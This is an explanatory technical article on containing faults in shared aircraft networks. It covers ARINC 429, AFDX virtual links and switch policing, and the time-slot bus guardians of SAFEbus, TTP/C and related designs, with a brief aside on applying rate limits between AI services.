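# Network-level fault containment: AFDX virtual links, bus guardians and limits on traffic between AI services

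## Why one faulty computer can silence a shared network

Network-level fault containment means building a computer network so that one faulty computer cannot use it to disable the others. Much of the subject was developed for aircraft, where the computers that run flight controls, engine controls, displays and navigation exchange data many times a second. When those computers share wires or switches, one that transmits without stopping can stop all the others from getting messages through. Aircraft designers have two main defences. A switch can discard whatever a sender transmits above a fixed limit, as in the network standard AFDX, or a separate device called a bus guardian can block a computer's transmissions outside its time slot.

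This problem might also matter to designers of systems made of many AI services, which are AI systems that each perform a bounded task on request, often for one another. These services share channels and capacity that a single service could use up. The aircraft methods may be worth borrowing if a limit outside a service can contain that failure before anyone has understood or repaired the service.

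### One sender, one set of wires

The older arrangement in airliners hardly had this problem. ARINC, a standards company, published its standard 429 for aircraft data wiring in 1978. According to *Deterministic Ethernet for Avionics* (Oishi, 2008), one unit transmits on a pair of wires, one or more others listen, and data moves in 32-bit words at either 12 to 14.5 or 100 kilobits per second. Each word carries a label identifying its kind of data, and a listening unit keeps the words it needs. Since each pair of wires has only one transmitter, units never have to take turns sending.

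The delay on such a link is easy to work out. ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX) Network* (2005), the standard that defines AFDX, takes ARINC 429 as its point of comparison and writes the total delay as

L = Ts + Tm + Tr

where Ts is the time a message spends in the sender, Tm its length divided by the speed of the wires, and Tr the time it spends in the receiver. All three are constant, so L is constant too. A 32-bit word at 100 kilobits per second occupies the wires for 0.32 milliseconds, whatever the rest of the aircraft is doing.

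Separate wires also keep faults from spreading. If one air data computer breaks down and fills its own wires with garbage, the units on other links exchange data as before. The units that relied on the broken computer still lose its data or receive wrong data, so the aircraft needs a second source for anything important.

Giving each transmitter its own wires, as ARINC 429 does, requires a lot of wiring. Two-way traffic needs two sets of wires, and *The Evolution of Avionics Networks From ARINC 429 to AFDX* (Fuchs, 2012) gives a limit of 19 receivers for each transmitter. Twenty units that all need to receive data from one another therefore take 20 sets of wires with 380 receiving connections, and more if a unit sends unrelated kinds of data on separate lines. Connecting the same twenty units to one switch takes twenty cables. Oishi, who worked for ARINC and had help from two Airbus contributors,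 estimated that AFDX saved about 100 kg on the Airbus A380 by eliminating most of its ARINC 429 lines. The A380's network served 23 major functions through about 120 connected units.

Rushby (2003), in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, calls an aircraft "federated" when each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, has its own fault-tolerant computer system and only minor connections to the rest. This adds to the expense of the wiring, because each function needs its own duplicate hardware and, as Fuchs points out, its own spare capacity. Newer "integrated" designs let several functions share processors and a network. Sharing removes much of the duplication, but it also removes the barrier that kept a fault inside the function where it began. Rushby calls the work of restoring that barrier "partitioning".

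### Four nodes on one bus

Suppose four computers, or nodes, called A, B, C and D, share one pair of wires, called a bus. The bus carries one message at a time, each message takes one millisecond, and each node sends one message every ten milliseconds, so the bus is busy for four milliseconds in every ten. If all four nodes have a message ready at the same moment, the last message to be sent waits three milliseconds.

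Now a fault makes C transmit continuously. A, B and D still work, but none of their messages gets through because C's signal either occupies the wires or corrupts any other signal on them. The aircraft loses the use of all four computers because one is broken. Engineers call this failure the babbling idiot.

C can do nearly as much harm without transmitting all the time. Suppose it sends eight messages every ten milliseconds instead of one. The four nodes together then produce eleven milliseconds of traffic every ten milliseconds. If messages leave in the order they became ready, the backlog grows by a millisecond each cycle. After one second, a new message from A waits about 100 milliseconds, ten times A's sending interval.

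Broster and Burns, in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*, define babbling in terms of commission faults, in which a node sends a message too early or when it should have sent none. A babbling node does this repeatedly and so takes more of the bus than it normally would. For their own analysis, they use a stricter definition and count even one early message as babbling, whether or not its content is correct, because engineers calculate the worst delay for every other message on the assumption that the early message would not be on the bus at that time.

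Message priorities and a second bus do not always stop C from silencing the other nodes. The Controller Area Network (CAN) bus uses priorities, always sending the message with the lowest number first. If C's runaway message has a high number, it delays the others by little more than a millisecond, the time a message already on the bus needs to finish. But if it has the lowest number, the other nodes may never transmit again, and the designer cannot know in advance which node will fail. A second bus does not help if every node transmits on both, because C can then babble on both.

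With a switch, C can no longer corrupt A's signal, because each node has its own cable to the switch. But messages from A and C to D still share D's cable. If C sends to D at full speed, A's messages queue behind C's until the switch runs out of memory and drops messages, including A's.

### What it means to contain a fault

A fault containment region is a part of a system that may fail as a whole but whose failure should not make other parts fail. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), which takes its definition from a 1994 work by Lala, requires that faults neither enter the region from outside nor spread beyond it. In the example above, node C is not a fault containment region, even if it has its own box, processor and power supply, because its fault reaches A, B and D through the bus.

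The boundary matters because reliability calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the regions fail independently. If two computers independently fail with a probability of one in 10,000 per hour each, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. If they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, losing both becomes about a thousand times more likely. According to Rushby, true independence generally requires separate power supplies and physical and electrical isolation, which designers generally pay for only in aircraft. In cars, they may put a guardian on the same chip as the network interface it restrains, though with its own clock.

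No design survives every fault, so engineers write down a fault hypothesis, which states the kinds and number of faults they claim the design can survive. Rushby also includes their arrival rate. Hermann Kopetz, whose group in Vienna developed one of the main time-triggered networks, starts the hypothesis with the choice of fault containment region. Kopetz (2004) also separates faults that must not affect essential services, such as the arbitrary failure of one chip, from rare events that the system should still try to recover from, such as a disturbance that briefly stops all communication and several nodes.

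The Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), an experimental aircraft computer of the 1970s and 1980s, shows why the arrival rate of failures matters. *Development and Evaluation of a Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) Computer* (Smith and Lala, 1984) assumed that each of the machine's ten replaceable units would fail on average once in 2,610 hours, and that the mean recovery time would be a quarter of a second. Some unit then fails about every 261 hours. The chance that one of the other nine fails during the recovery is about one in four million, so two failures overlap with a probability of roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Only some overlaps cause the whole computer to fail, and the full model put the probability of that at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one hour. For a ten-hour flight it was 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the goal of 10⁻⁹, because a second failure could arrive before the machine had recovered from the first.

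That model covered random hardware failures but not design errors. Rushby likewise limits the fault hypothesis to physical faults for the four networks he compares, and says other work, in design and certification, has to exclude design faults. This kind of hypothesis therefore doesn't cover a mistake present in every copy of a program.

Within the hypothesis, the distinction between value faults and timing faults matters most for a shared network. A value fault is a wrong message sent at the right moment, such as an altitude of 12,000 feet when the aircraft is at 10,000. A timing fault is a message sent at the wrong moment or too often, such as the correct altitude sent late or fifty times. The usual defence against value faults is to have three computers calculate the same quantity and let each receiver take the majority result. But receivers can vote only on copies that arrive, and a babbling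 node on a shared bus can block all three copies.

A device that limits when or how often a node may transmit can stop a faulty node from babbling without interpreting the data in its messages. Because it doesn't check the data, it will also pass an incorrect altitude of 12,000 feet if the message is on time. Rate limits and time slots protect against timing faults, but the system needs a separate defence against wrong values.

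### Why ordinary Ethernet has no worst case

Ethernet was the obvious candidate for a shared aircraft network because it was fast, cheap and familiar, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum delivery time for messages.

Control systems need that number. A flight control computer reads its sensors, calculates a correction, sends it to the actuators and starts again. If a correction arrives late, the aircraft's state has already changed, and the correction can push it the wrong way. According to Rushby, a network of this kind that crashes in operation must restart within about ten milliseconds, or the whole system may go out of control. A low average delay is not enough. The accepted failure rate for the most critical aircraft functions is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, so even one excessive delay a month is far too many.

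In the original Ethernet, all stations shared one channel. A station listened, transmitted if the channel was quiet, and detected a collision if another station had started too. The colliding stations each waited a random time and tried again, but the retries could also collide. Fuchs notes that this can repeat almost indefinitely and jam the bus. Office networks can tolerate such losses because software resends the missing data, but the resent data arrives too late for a control loop.

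Modern Ethernet gives each station its own cable to a switch, with separate wires for each direction. This prevents collisions, but frames, the units in which Ethernet carries data, can still queue inside the switch. If two 1,000-byte frames arrive together at 100 megabits per second and need the same outgoing cable, one must wait 80 microseconds plus the short gap required between frames. That delay is harmless, and engineers can calculate it if they know how many frames might arrive together.

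Ordinary Ethernet cannot guarantee a maximum delay, even when every sender is working correctly. ARINC's standard explains why by treating frames as random arrivals that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a known average rate. If an average of one frame per millisecond arrives for a given outgoing cable, five or more will arrive in the same millisecond about once every 270 milliseconds, and ten or more about once every two and a half hours. The probability never reaches zero for any number of frames, so neither the queue nor the delay has an upper limit. ARINC adds that a typical Ethernet network has no known way to limit how much one end system (the network interface of an aircraft computer) sends in a short interval, and therefore no way to limit the effect of a fault there.

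AFDX keeps the Ethernet hardware but limits traffic that would otherwise arrive at random. Each sender transmits over virtual links, which are fixed one-way connections with a maximum bandwidth each, and the switches discard any traffic above that maximum. Because every flow is limited, an engineer can calculate the maximum delay for each one before the aircraft flies.

### From FTMP to AFDX

Broster and Burns trace the bus guardian to FTMP, a machine described by Hopkins, Smith and Lala in *FTMP* (1978). The idea is slightly older, since Hopkins and Smith had already named a "bus guardian unit" in *The Architectural Elements of a Symmetric Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor* (1975). They explained the reason for it in their patent *Synchronous Fault Tolerant Multi-Processor System*, filed in April 1975 and granted in 1977. Earlier proposals had no reliable way to disconnect a broken unit from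 a common bus, so a single failure might bring down the entire system.

In FTMP, each replaceable unit contained two guardians, and either one could block the unit's access to a bus line. The guardians acted only on commands sent by a majority of a group of three processors, so a single processor could not change its own connection. These guardians controlled which line a unit could use, whereas "guardian" today usually means a device that controls when a node may transmit, as in the later time-triggered networks.

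Honeywell's SAFEbus brought guardians into airline service in the 1990s, inside the cabinet of shared computers at the centre of the Boeing 777. Each node has two bus interfaces, and each acts as guardian to the other. By 2003 SAFEbus had been flying for nearly a decade, and Rushby judged it the most mature and most expensive of the four networks he compared.

During the same decade, Kopetz and his colleagues at the Technical University of Vienna published the Time-Triggered Architecture, in which every node transmits on a schedule fixed in advance. Audi adopted it for cars and Honeywell for aircraft controls. Rushby also lists the A380's cabin pressure control among its uses.

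Rushby argued in 2003 that time-triggered operation was the only choice for safety-critical systems, because without it nobody could predict delays well enough after a failure. AFDX, which Airbus developed for the A380 and ARINC published as a standard in 2005, is an exception. Its senders have no common clock or time slots, and delays are predictable because each flow has a traffic limit. Airbus also used AFDX on the A400M military transport, and Boeing used it on the 787. According to Fuchs, the A380 still carries ARINC 429, which uses separate wires, as a fallback for its AFDX network.

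## How AFDX gives every sender a fixed budget

In AFDX, virtual links replace ARINC 429's separate sets of wires. Each runs from one end system to one or more others, and many share the same cables and switches. An end system spaces out its frames to stay within each link's maximum bandwidth. If a fault makes it send more, the switch at the other end of its cable discards the excess.

The current edition of the AFDX standard is ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet Network* (2009), a revision of the 2005 text. Later descriptions still give the 2005 limits and checks. *Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols* (Scarduelli, Bourdil and colleagues, 2018) lists the same permitted intervals between frames and the same timing limits. *Aerospace Bridge Policing and Stream Isolation Requirements* (2021), a set of slides from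 the IEEE 802.1 working group, which writes standards for Ethernet switches, lists the same checks inside the switch.

### A route fixed before the flight

An ordinary Ethernet switch works out its routes by recording which cable each address last sent from, and it deletes addresses that haven't sent anything for a while. Finding a route to a new or deleted address takes an unpredictable amount of time, so ARINC gives each AFDX switch a fixed table of routes.

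The destination address of an AFDX frame identifies a virtual link rather than a receiver. Its first 32 bits are the same throughout the network, and the last 16 are the link's number. For each link, the switch's table gives the port (the socket for one cable) where frames should arrive, the ports they should leave through, and the link's priority and traffic limits. A failed computer can therefore reach only the receivers already assigned to its links.

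Maintenance staff load the tables on the ground. Every switch in the aircraft gets the same file and uses the part for its own position, which it reads from the wiring of its connector. In flight, a switch accepts no new file, so a faulty computer has no way to get a larger budget. The switch also does not read the connector again, so a broken pin can't make it change to another table.

According to Scarduelli and colleagues, a typical industrial network can have more than 100 end systems and thousands of virtual links. They also give the settings of twelve links in an Airbus flight management system, taken from Michael Lauer's doctoral thesis, and the table below shows some of them. The last column includes 20 extra bytes per frame, because eight bytes mark the start of each frame and a silence lasting as long as twelve bytes follows it.

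| From | To | Minimum interval | Largest frame | Maximum bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot's keyboard | Two flight managers | 32 ms | 75 bytes | 23.8 kbit/s |
| Flight manager | Cockpit display | 8 ms | 625 bytes | 645 kbit/s |
| Flight manager | Navigation database | 16 ms | 125 bytes | 72.5 kbit/s |
| Navigation database | Flight manager | 64 ms | 500 bytes | 65 kbit/s |
| Pressure sensor unit | Air data computer | 32 ms | 64 bytes | 21 kbit/s |

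All twelve links together need at most about 1.7 megabits per second, less than 2% of what one AFDX cable can carry. These budgets are small because most aircraft data consists of short messages sent at regular intervals. A single computer transmitting without pause could use nearly sixty times as much bandwidth as all twelve links combined.

### Shaping in the end system

When an application sends data, the end system queues it for the right virtual link. The end system then shapes the traffic, which means it releases at most one frame from that queue in each bandwidth allocation gap (BAG), the link's minimum interval between frames.

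ARINC permits gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 milliseconds, and chose powers of two to keep end systems simple. The restriction wastes some bandwidth. For example, an application that produces data every 10 milliseconds needs a gap of 8 milliseconds, so the network reserves 125 frames a second for it although it sends only 100. Budgets range from about 5 kilobits per second to 12.3 megabits per second, which allows a full-size frame every millisecond.

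*A Modeling Framework for Schedulability Analysis of Distributed Avionics Systems* (2018) includes a case study in which a virtual link carries a 306-byte message from one application to three others. The link has a maximum frame of 200 bytes and a gap of 8 milliseconds between frames, so the end system splits the message in two and sends the second part 8 milliseconds after the first. Sending the whole message at once would require a larger maximum frame, which would reserve more bandwidth for the link.

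Shaping also protects applications that share a computer. If one of them has a software fault and writes a thousand messages at once, its queue fills, and the end system discards the overflow and reports an error to that application. The others keep all their bandwidth because ARINC's rules don't let two applications send on the same virtual link.

All these links leave through one cable, however. If several frames become due at the same moment, they have to go one after another, and the resulting variation in their timing is called jitter. ARINC sets two limits on it at the end system's output:

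maximum jitter ≤ 40 µs + Σ (20 + Lmax) × 8 / Nbw

maximum jitter ≤ 500 µs

The sum runs over all the end system's virtual links and is the time needed to send one frame from each. Lmax is each link's largest frame in bytes, excluding the 20 extra bytes, and Nbw is the cable's speed in bits per second. The 40 microseconds allow for hardware delays.

At 100 megabits per second, a 200-byte frame takes 17.6 microseconds. Ten links with frames of this size may have 216 microseconds of jitter, and 26 links may have 498. Full-size frames take 123 microseconds each, so only three links can send them while keeping jitter below 500 microseconds. A busier end system has to schedule its transmissions so that fewer frames become due together, and ARINC makes the network's designer responsible for checking this.

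### What the switch checks first

The switch starts by checking whether each frame is valid, which ARINC calls filtering. It discards a frame if:

- it is shorter than 64 bytes or longer than 1,518, or does not contain a whole number of bytes
- it is longer than its virtual link allows
- its contents do not match the frame check sequence, a value that the sender calculates from the data so that receivers can detect damage
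- its address does not belong to a virtual link in the table
- it arrived at a port where that virtual link should not appear

Checking the arrival port prevents a failed computer from using another computer's budget. With the nodes A, B, C and D now connected to a switch, a fault in C could put A's virtual link number into C's frames. The switch rejects those frames because they arrived on C's cable. Without the check, it would charge them to A's budget and then discard A's own frames for exceeding it.

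ARINC requires the switch to filter and police every frame, even when a sender transmits minimum-size frames as fast as the port can receive them, which is about 148,800 a second, or one every 6.72 microseconds. If the checks were slower, frames would pile up in front of them and the switch would lose good traffic along with the bad.

### The account

A valid frame must still fit the budget of its virtual link. The switch tracks each link's budget in bytes, refilling it at a steady rate and reducing it whenever it accepts a frame. This method is called a token bucket. If too few bytes remain for a frame, the switch discards the frame. This is called policing.

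The account starts full. Its cap and refill rate are

cap = Smax × (1 + J / BAG)

refill rate = Smax / BAG

where Smax is the link's largest frame including the 20 extra bytes, and J is the largest jitter that the switch should tolerate. Once the account reaches the cap, it stops growing, so a link that has been silent for an hour cannot save up an hour's worth of frames.

ARINC offers two versions of the rule for accepting a frame:

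- **Byte-based:** the switch accepts the frame if the account exceeds the frame's own size, and subtracts that size.
- **Frame-based:** the switch accepts the frame if the account exceeds Smax, and subtracts Smax however short the frame is.

If the account is too low, the switch discards the frame, increments a counter that maintenance software can read, and leaves the account unchanged.

For the link with 200-byte frames, Smax is 220 bytes. With a gap of 8 milliseconds and a jitter of 0.5 milliseconds, the cap is 220 × (1 + 0.5/8) = 233.75 bytes, and the account gains 27.5 bytes per millisecond.

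The 13.75 bytes above Smax keep the switch from discarding a healthy sender's frames because of jitter. If jitter delays one frame by 0.5 milliseconds and the next leaves on time, they are only 7.5 milliseconds apart. The first frame reduces the account from 233.75 bytes to 13.75. In 7.5 milliseconds the account gains 206.25 bytes and reaches 220, just enough for the second frame. With a cap of 220, the account would have reached only 206.25 bytes, and the switch would have discarded the second frame.

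### What happens when the sender babbles

Suppose the end system fails and transmits 220-byte frames on this link without pause. At 100 megabits per second, it sends about 56,800 frames a second, or one every 17.6 microseconds.

| Time after first frame | Account on arrival | Result | Account afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 233.75 bytes | accepted | 13.75 bytes |
| 0.0176 ms | 14.23 bytes | discarded | 14.23 bytes |
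| about 7.5 ms | 220 bytes | accepted | close to 0 |
| about 15.5 ms | 220 bytes | accepted | close to 0 |
| about 23.5 ms | 220 bytes | accepted | close to 0 |

The extra 13.75 bytes let the second frame through after about 7.5 milliseconds, and later frames follow every 8 milliseconds. The switch accepts 126 frames in the first second and 125 in each later second, discarding more than 99.7% of what arrives. The accepted frames use 0.22% of an outgoing cable's capacity, the same share a healthy sender could have used.

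If the babbling computer is C and its frames go to D, a message from A to D waits behind C's traffic for at most 17.6 microseconds, the time it takes to send one frame. Without policing, C could fill D's cable. In any period of length t, the account lets through at most Smax × (1 + (J + t)/BAG) bytes, whatever the sender does. Engineers start from this limit when they calculate maximum delays.

The byte-based version is weaker against a sender that babbles with short frames. A minimum-size frame takes 84 bytes on the cable, so the same account would accept two at once and then one about every 3 milliseconds, or 327 a second instead of 125. The number of bytes stays within the budget, but switches and receivers have more frames to process. Yao, Qiu and Kwak (2009) showed in *Leaky bucket algorithms in AFDX* that the byte-based account can maintain the minimum interval between frames only if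 all the link's frames are the same size, in which case it works exactly like the frame-based one.

When the switch counts bytes, ARINC deals with this by also giving each link a minimum frame size. The switch discards anything shorter, which limits how many frames can fit into the budget. Frame-based policing needs no such minimum, but a short frame uses as much of the budget as a long one.

A frame that has queued in one switch reaches the next with more jitter, so the designer has to set a larger J there. ARINC requires switches to support J values up to 10 milliseconds. At that maximum, the example's account could hold 495 bytes, enough for two frames back to back, and a link with a gap of 1 millisecond could send eleven. The larger J makes little difference when an end system babbles, because the first switch has already limited its traffic using the smaller J. It matters more if the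 first switch fails, because the next switch has to contain the fault with a looser limit.

### Why a discarded frame costs nothing

Frames that the switch discards do not count against the sender's budget. ARINC rejected counting them because the purpose is to limit a flow to its budget, and counting discarded frames could block the flow entirely.

If a fault in the end system's timer makes it send a frame every 7 milliseconds instead of every 8, the first frame passes and leaves 13.75 bytes in the account. When the second arrives, the account holds only 206.25 bytes, too few for the frame, so the switch discards it. By the third, 14 milliseconds after the first, the account is full again. Every other frame gets through, so the receivers get fresh data every 14 milliseconds.

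If discarded frames also used up budget, the switch would accept a frame only if enough time had passed since the previous one, whether that one was accepted or discarded. With a frame arriving every 7 milliseconds, that gap would never occur. The receivers would get one frame and then nothing, even though the computer might still be calculating correct values.

Under this rule, the slightly fast sender gets about 71 frames a second through the switch, fewer than the 125 from the sender that babbles at full speed. The babbler always has another frame arriving when the account reaches 220 bytes. The slightly fast sender does not, so the account fills to its cap and gains no more credit until the next frame arrives. The switch keeps each sender within its budget but does not ensure that a faulty sender gets all of it.

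### Why the end system and the switch both limit traffic

The switch polices traffic even though the end system already shapes it to nearly the same limit, because the fault that makes an end system babble may well have disabled its shaper too. The shaper is part of the end system, so both are in the same fault containment region. The switch is separate hardware with its own copy of the budget, so it can still enforce the limit when the end system cannot.

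Policing alone would discard some normal traffic. Without a shaper, the end system would send the two halves of the 306-byte message within microseconds of each other. The switch would accept the first and discard the second, and the message would never arrive complete because AFDX does not resend lost frames at this level. The shaper prevents this by delaying the second half, which is safe because it has to store data only for its own end system's applications.

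A switch discards excess frames immediately instead of delaying them, which leaves its memory free for traffic from healthy senders. ARINC requires room for at least 512 frames at each output port. If the switch stored a babbling sender's excess frames and released 125 a second, 512 places would be full after 9 milliseconds.

### What shared accounts give up

ARINC lets several virtual links share one account. The links must have the same gap and frame sizes, and the switch applies the largest jitter value in the group to all of them.

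ARINC's example is the transfer of software and data between aircraft computers and a data loader. Many computers need a link to the loader but rarely use it at the same time, so a separate budget for each would mostly go unused. The transfer software can also recover from a limited number of lost frames.

The links in such a group are no longer protected from one another. Suppose two computers share the 233.75-byte account and one of them babbles. It uses the budget almost as soon as 220 bytes are available, so a 220-byte frame from the other computer gets through only if it arrives in the few microseconds before the babbler's next frame. If the healthy computer's frames arrived at random times, about one in a thousand would get through. The healthy computer is blocked nearly as completely as it would be on a shared bus with a babbling idiot. ARINC warns that sharing removes the bandwidth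 guarantee and prefers one account per link for safety, but it leaves the choice to the designer.

### Two copies of the network

Policing protects the network from end systems, but a switch can also fail. AFDX therefore has two separate sets of switches and cables, A and B. By default, an end system sends every frame on both, with at most half a millisecond between the copies. Each frame has a one-byte sequence number, and the receiving end system delivers the first valid copy and discards the other. If a switch on network A stops working, the copies on B still arrive.

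The sequence numbers also protect receivers from a switch that babbles. On each network, a receiver accepts only the next two numbers after the last one it received, or zero, which a sender uses after a restart. Accepting the second number lets the receiver tolerate a single lost frame. ARINC describes a switch on network B that keeps repeating frame 9 when frame 2 is due. The receivers discard every copy and continue with the frames from network A.

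Duplication does not recover every lost frame. The receiver delivers frames only in increasing order, so if frame 2 gets lost on network A and frame 3 arrives on A before the copy of frame 2 arrives on network B, the receiver discards that copy.

The second network also does not protect against a faulty sender, because the sender transmits the same frames on both networks. An error in the configuration file can affect both networks too, since all the switches load the same file.

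### What AFDX leaves unprotected

The receivers that need the babbler's data will probably lose it. In the example, the switch forwards 125 frames a second to them. But if the failed end system numbers its frames in the usual way, each accepted frame is 454 or 455 places after the one before. Because the numbers start again after 255, the receiver sees a jump of 199 or 200 and rejects the frame. If the end system repeats one frame endlessly, the check rejects that too. A designer can turn the check off for a link, but the application then gets whichever frames arrived when the account was full. Frames that the switch accepts from the sender with the fast timer still pass the check, because losing every other frame leaves numbers that are two apart, which the check allows.

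A failed end system can also block its other virtual links, because they share the same cable to the switch. If the babbling fills that cable, their frames never arrive, even though each link still has its full budget at the switch. If several applications share the computer, one broken network interface can block traffic from all of them. IEEE 802.1 notes this exception in its summary of AFDX, which says each link stays independent of failures elsewhere in the network, "but not on data path".

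A failed end system might also babble on all its links in turn. The switch then accepts the sum of their budgets, which is harmless if the designer has left room for every link to run at its maximum. Policing does not check that the combined budgets fit the capacity of an output cable. Nine links at the largest permitted budget of 12.3 megabits per second each would overload a 100-megabit cable even if every sender stayed within its limit. The switch would run out of buffer space and discard frames from healthy computers.

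Wrong data sent within the budget passes every check. The frame check sequence detects damage in transit, but the sender calculates it from whatever data it has, so a false altitude gets a matching check value and arrives over both networks.

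## How bus guardians confine a node to its time slot

On a time-triggered bus, each node has fixed slots in a schedule, and a bus guardian blocks its transmissions at all other times. AFDX, by contrast, limits how much each sender may transmit but not exactly when.

### Taking turns by the clock

Suppose the four nodes A, B, C and D share a bus again, and each has a slot of 250 microseconds. A transmits from 0 to 250, B from 250 to 500, C from 500 to 750 and D from 750 to 1,000. The round takes one millisecond, and then A starts the next one. Every node has the schedule before the system starts, so healthy nodes never compete for the bus. If C's data become ready just after its slot has begun, they wait almost a full round, but traffic from the other nodes cannot lengthen that wait.

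Rushby notes that messages on such a bus need no addresses, because the time of a message identifies its sender and receivers. This makes messages shorter and removes one way for a faulty node to pose as another. AFDX prevents such impersonation by checking the port where a frame arrives. A time-slotted bus is less flexible, however, because a node with urgent data still has to wait for its slot. Some designs can switch between several schedules, but the flight schedule in SAFEbus contains no command for leaving it.

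The nodes also have to agree on the time. Two clocks that drift apart by one part in 10,000 differ by 2 microseconds after 20 milliseconds, so the nodes have to keep correcting them. If the bus relied on a single master clock, that clock's failure could stop the whole bus, and if two clocks disagreed, the nodes couldn't tell which was wrong. According to Rushby, a system needs at least four clocks to tolerate one that fails arbitrarily, because such a clock can show different times to different nodes.

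TTP/C, the communication protocol of Kopetz's Time-Triggered Architecture, synchronizes clocks without extra wires. The schedule gives the time when each message should arrive. A receiving node subtracts this time, and a fixed allowance for the trip along the wires, from the actual arrival time to get the difference between the sender's clock and its own. From four such differences, it ignores the largest and the smallest and corrects its clock by the average of the other two. Suppose the differences are −1, 0, +1 and +400 microseconds, the last from a broken clock. The node corrects its clock by half a microsecond, whereas an average of all four would have moved it by 100.

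### What the guardian adds

The schedule alone gives no protection against a node that fails to recognise the reserved slots, as Rushby (2001) points out in *Bus Architectures For Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. If C babbles, all four slots in every round are lost.

A guardian for C has its own clock and its own copy of the schedule. In each round, it opens C's path to the bus at 500 microseconds and closes it at 750, whatever C is doing, so it doesn't have to detect that C has failed. C can now babble only during its own 250-microsecond slot, a quarter of the round. A, B and D exchange messages as before, although they no longer get usable data from C.

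### Why the window needs a margin

The guardian's clock and C's clock never agree perfectly. Suppose that any two healthy clocks agree within 2 microseconds, that C transmits for its full 250 microseconds, and that the guardian opens the path for exactly 250 microseconds. If the guardian's clock is 2 microseconds behind C's, the guardian opens the path too late and blocks the start of a healthy message.

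C therefore has to start a little after its guardian opens the window and stop a little before the guardian closes it. If the window is open from 500 to 750 microseconds by the guardian's clock, C should transmit from 502 to 748 by its own. D then starts at 752. This also protects D when C babbles, because C's guardian closes the path no later than 752 by D's clock.

Rushby's general rule is that the gap between messages must be at least as long as the largest difference between clocks, which is 2 microseconds in this example. The guardian's clock adds a second possible error, so the gap must be 4 microseconds, plus an allowance for signal travel time. Each node loses 1.6% of its slot. If the clocks agreed only within 20 microseconds, the loss would be 16%, which is why designers of these networks build clock synchronisation into hardware.

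### A message at the edge of the window

Suppose a fault makes C transmit 2 microseconds late, from 504 to 750 by the guardian's clock. The message ends just as the window closes, so the guardian passes all of it. Each receiver then accepts the message only if, by the receiver's own clock, it begins within 2 microseconds of the expected time, 502. A's and B's clocks are half a microsecond behind the guardian's, so by their clocks the message begins at 503.5 and they accept it. D's clock is half a microsecond ahead, so by its clock the message begins at 504.5 and D rejects it.

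All three receivers are working correctly, and their clocks agree within 1 microsecond, but only some of them accept C's message as valid. Engineers call this a slightly-off-specification fault, in which a signal is so close to the limit of validity that some receivers accept it and others reject it.

Designers can make the receivers' windows wide enough that every receiver accepts any complete message that a working guardian lets through. Receivers can still disagree if C transmits so late that the guardian cuts off the end of the message. Normally the checksum, a check value like the one in an AFDX frame, then fails at every receiver and they all reject the message. But on a 25-megabit-per-second bus, each bit lasts 40 nanoseconds, and the cut may come in the middle of the last one. Some receivers may then read the remaining half as a complete bit and accept the message, while others reject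 it.

Slightly-off-specification faults also occur in voltage. A weak transmitter may produce a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, or a signal that rises too slowly from one level to the other. A guardian that only opens and closes the path passes these signals on unchanged.

Disagreement between computers about which of them are working can be more dangerous than a lost message. Kopetz and Bauer's *The Time-Triggered Architecture* describes a car in which four computers each control one brake. If one brake fails, the other three computers redistribute the braking force among the remaining brakes. This works only if all four computers have the same information about which brakes are working. If one computer can receive messages but not send them, it keeps braking as if all four brakes were sharing the force, while the other three brake as if its brake had failed.

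TTP/C restores agreement by majority. The nodes keep a common list of working members, and when some have received a message and others have not, the protocol removes the smaller group from the list. In the example, A and B received C's message and D did not, so D has to leave and rejoin later, although nothing is wrong with it. Rushby calls this behaviour "Draconian". The remaining nodes have consistent data, but C has disabled D without transmitting outside its own slot.

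### What each guardian shares with its node

A guardian should be a separate fault containment region from its node, ideally with its own clock, schedule, power supply and chip. Each of these adds to the cost, and the designs Rushby compared in 2001 and 2002 make different compromises. Two of them, FlexRay and SPIDER, were still under development at the time. FlexRay came from a group of car and electronics companies that included BMW and DaimlerChrysler, and SPIDER was a research network at NASA.

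| Design | Where the guardian is | What it shares with the node | Fault that could defeat both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFEbus | In a second interface at the same node | Cabinet | Destruction of the cabinet |
| TTP/C on a bus | On the node's chip | Chip, power supply, signal for the start of the round | Power or chip failure, or a false start signal |
| TTP/C with a star | In a central hub | No hardware at the node | No single hardware fault at the node |
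| FlexRay | On the node's chip, one for each channel | Chip, power supply | Power or chip failure |
| SPIDER | In separate units between the nodes | Possibly the same enclosure as the node's interface | Physical damage to that enclosure |

None of these arrangements protects against a mistake in the schedule itself. The guardian may have a separate copy, but if the designers mistakenly gave C's slot to D, both copies contain the error.

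SAFEbus comes closest to complete independence at the node. Each node has two interfaces that guard each other, and each drives two of the four bus lines. Each interface keeps its own time and its own copy of the schedule. The guarding matters even when the nodes are setting their clocks. All interfaces put a four-bit pulse on the clock lines and set their clocks by the end of the combined pulse. A faulty interface could hold the pulse too long and delay all the others, but its partner cuts the pulse off at the end of the window. The remaining delay affects only the two lines that the faulty interface drives, and every interface can correct for it because it reads all four lines.

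This protection requires a complete second interface at every node, and Rushby put the cost at a few hundred dollars per node. The Boeing 777 also carries a second copy of the whole system in another cabinet to protect against physical damage.

The early TTP/C guardians were cheaper. They had their own oscillators, the components that drive a clock, but could not synchronise themselves with the rest of the bus, so each guardian relied on its node to signal the start of the round. If a fault makes C give this signal 250 microseconds late, the guardian opens the path during D's slot. C's message then collides with D's, and both are lost. The other nodes remove C from the list because it sent nothing in its own slot, and D because its message was unreadable, and continue without them.

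According to Rushby, C cannot repeat this, because the guardian strictly limits how far the start signal may move from one round to the next. He considered even a single occurrence extremely unlikely. The risk from a shared power supply is harder to limit. A weak supply is the most likely cause of the in-between voltages and slow edges described above, and it may also affect a guardian on the same supply.

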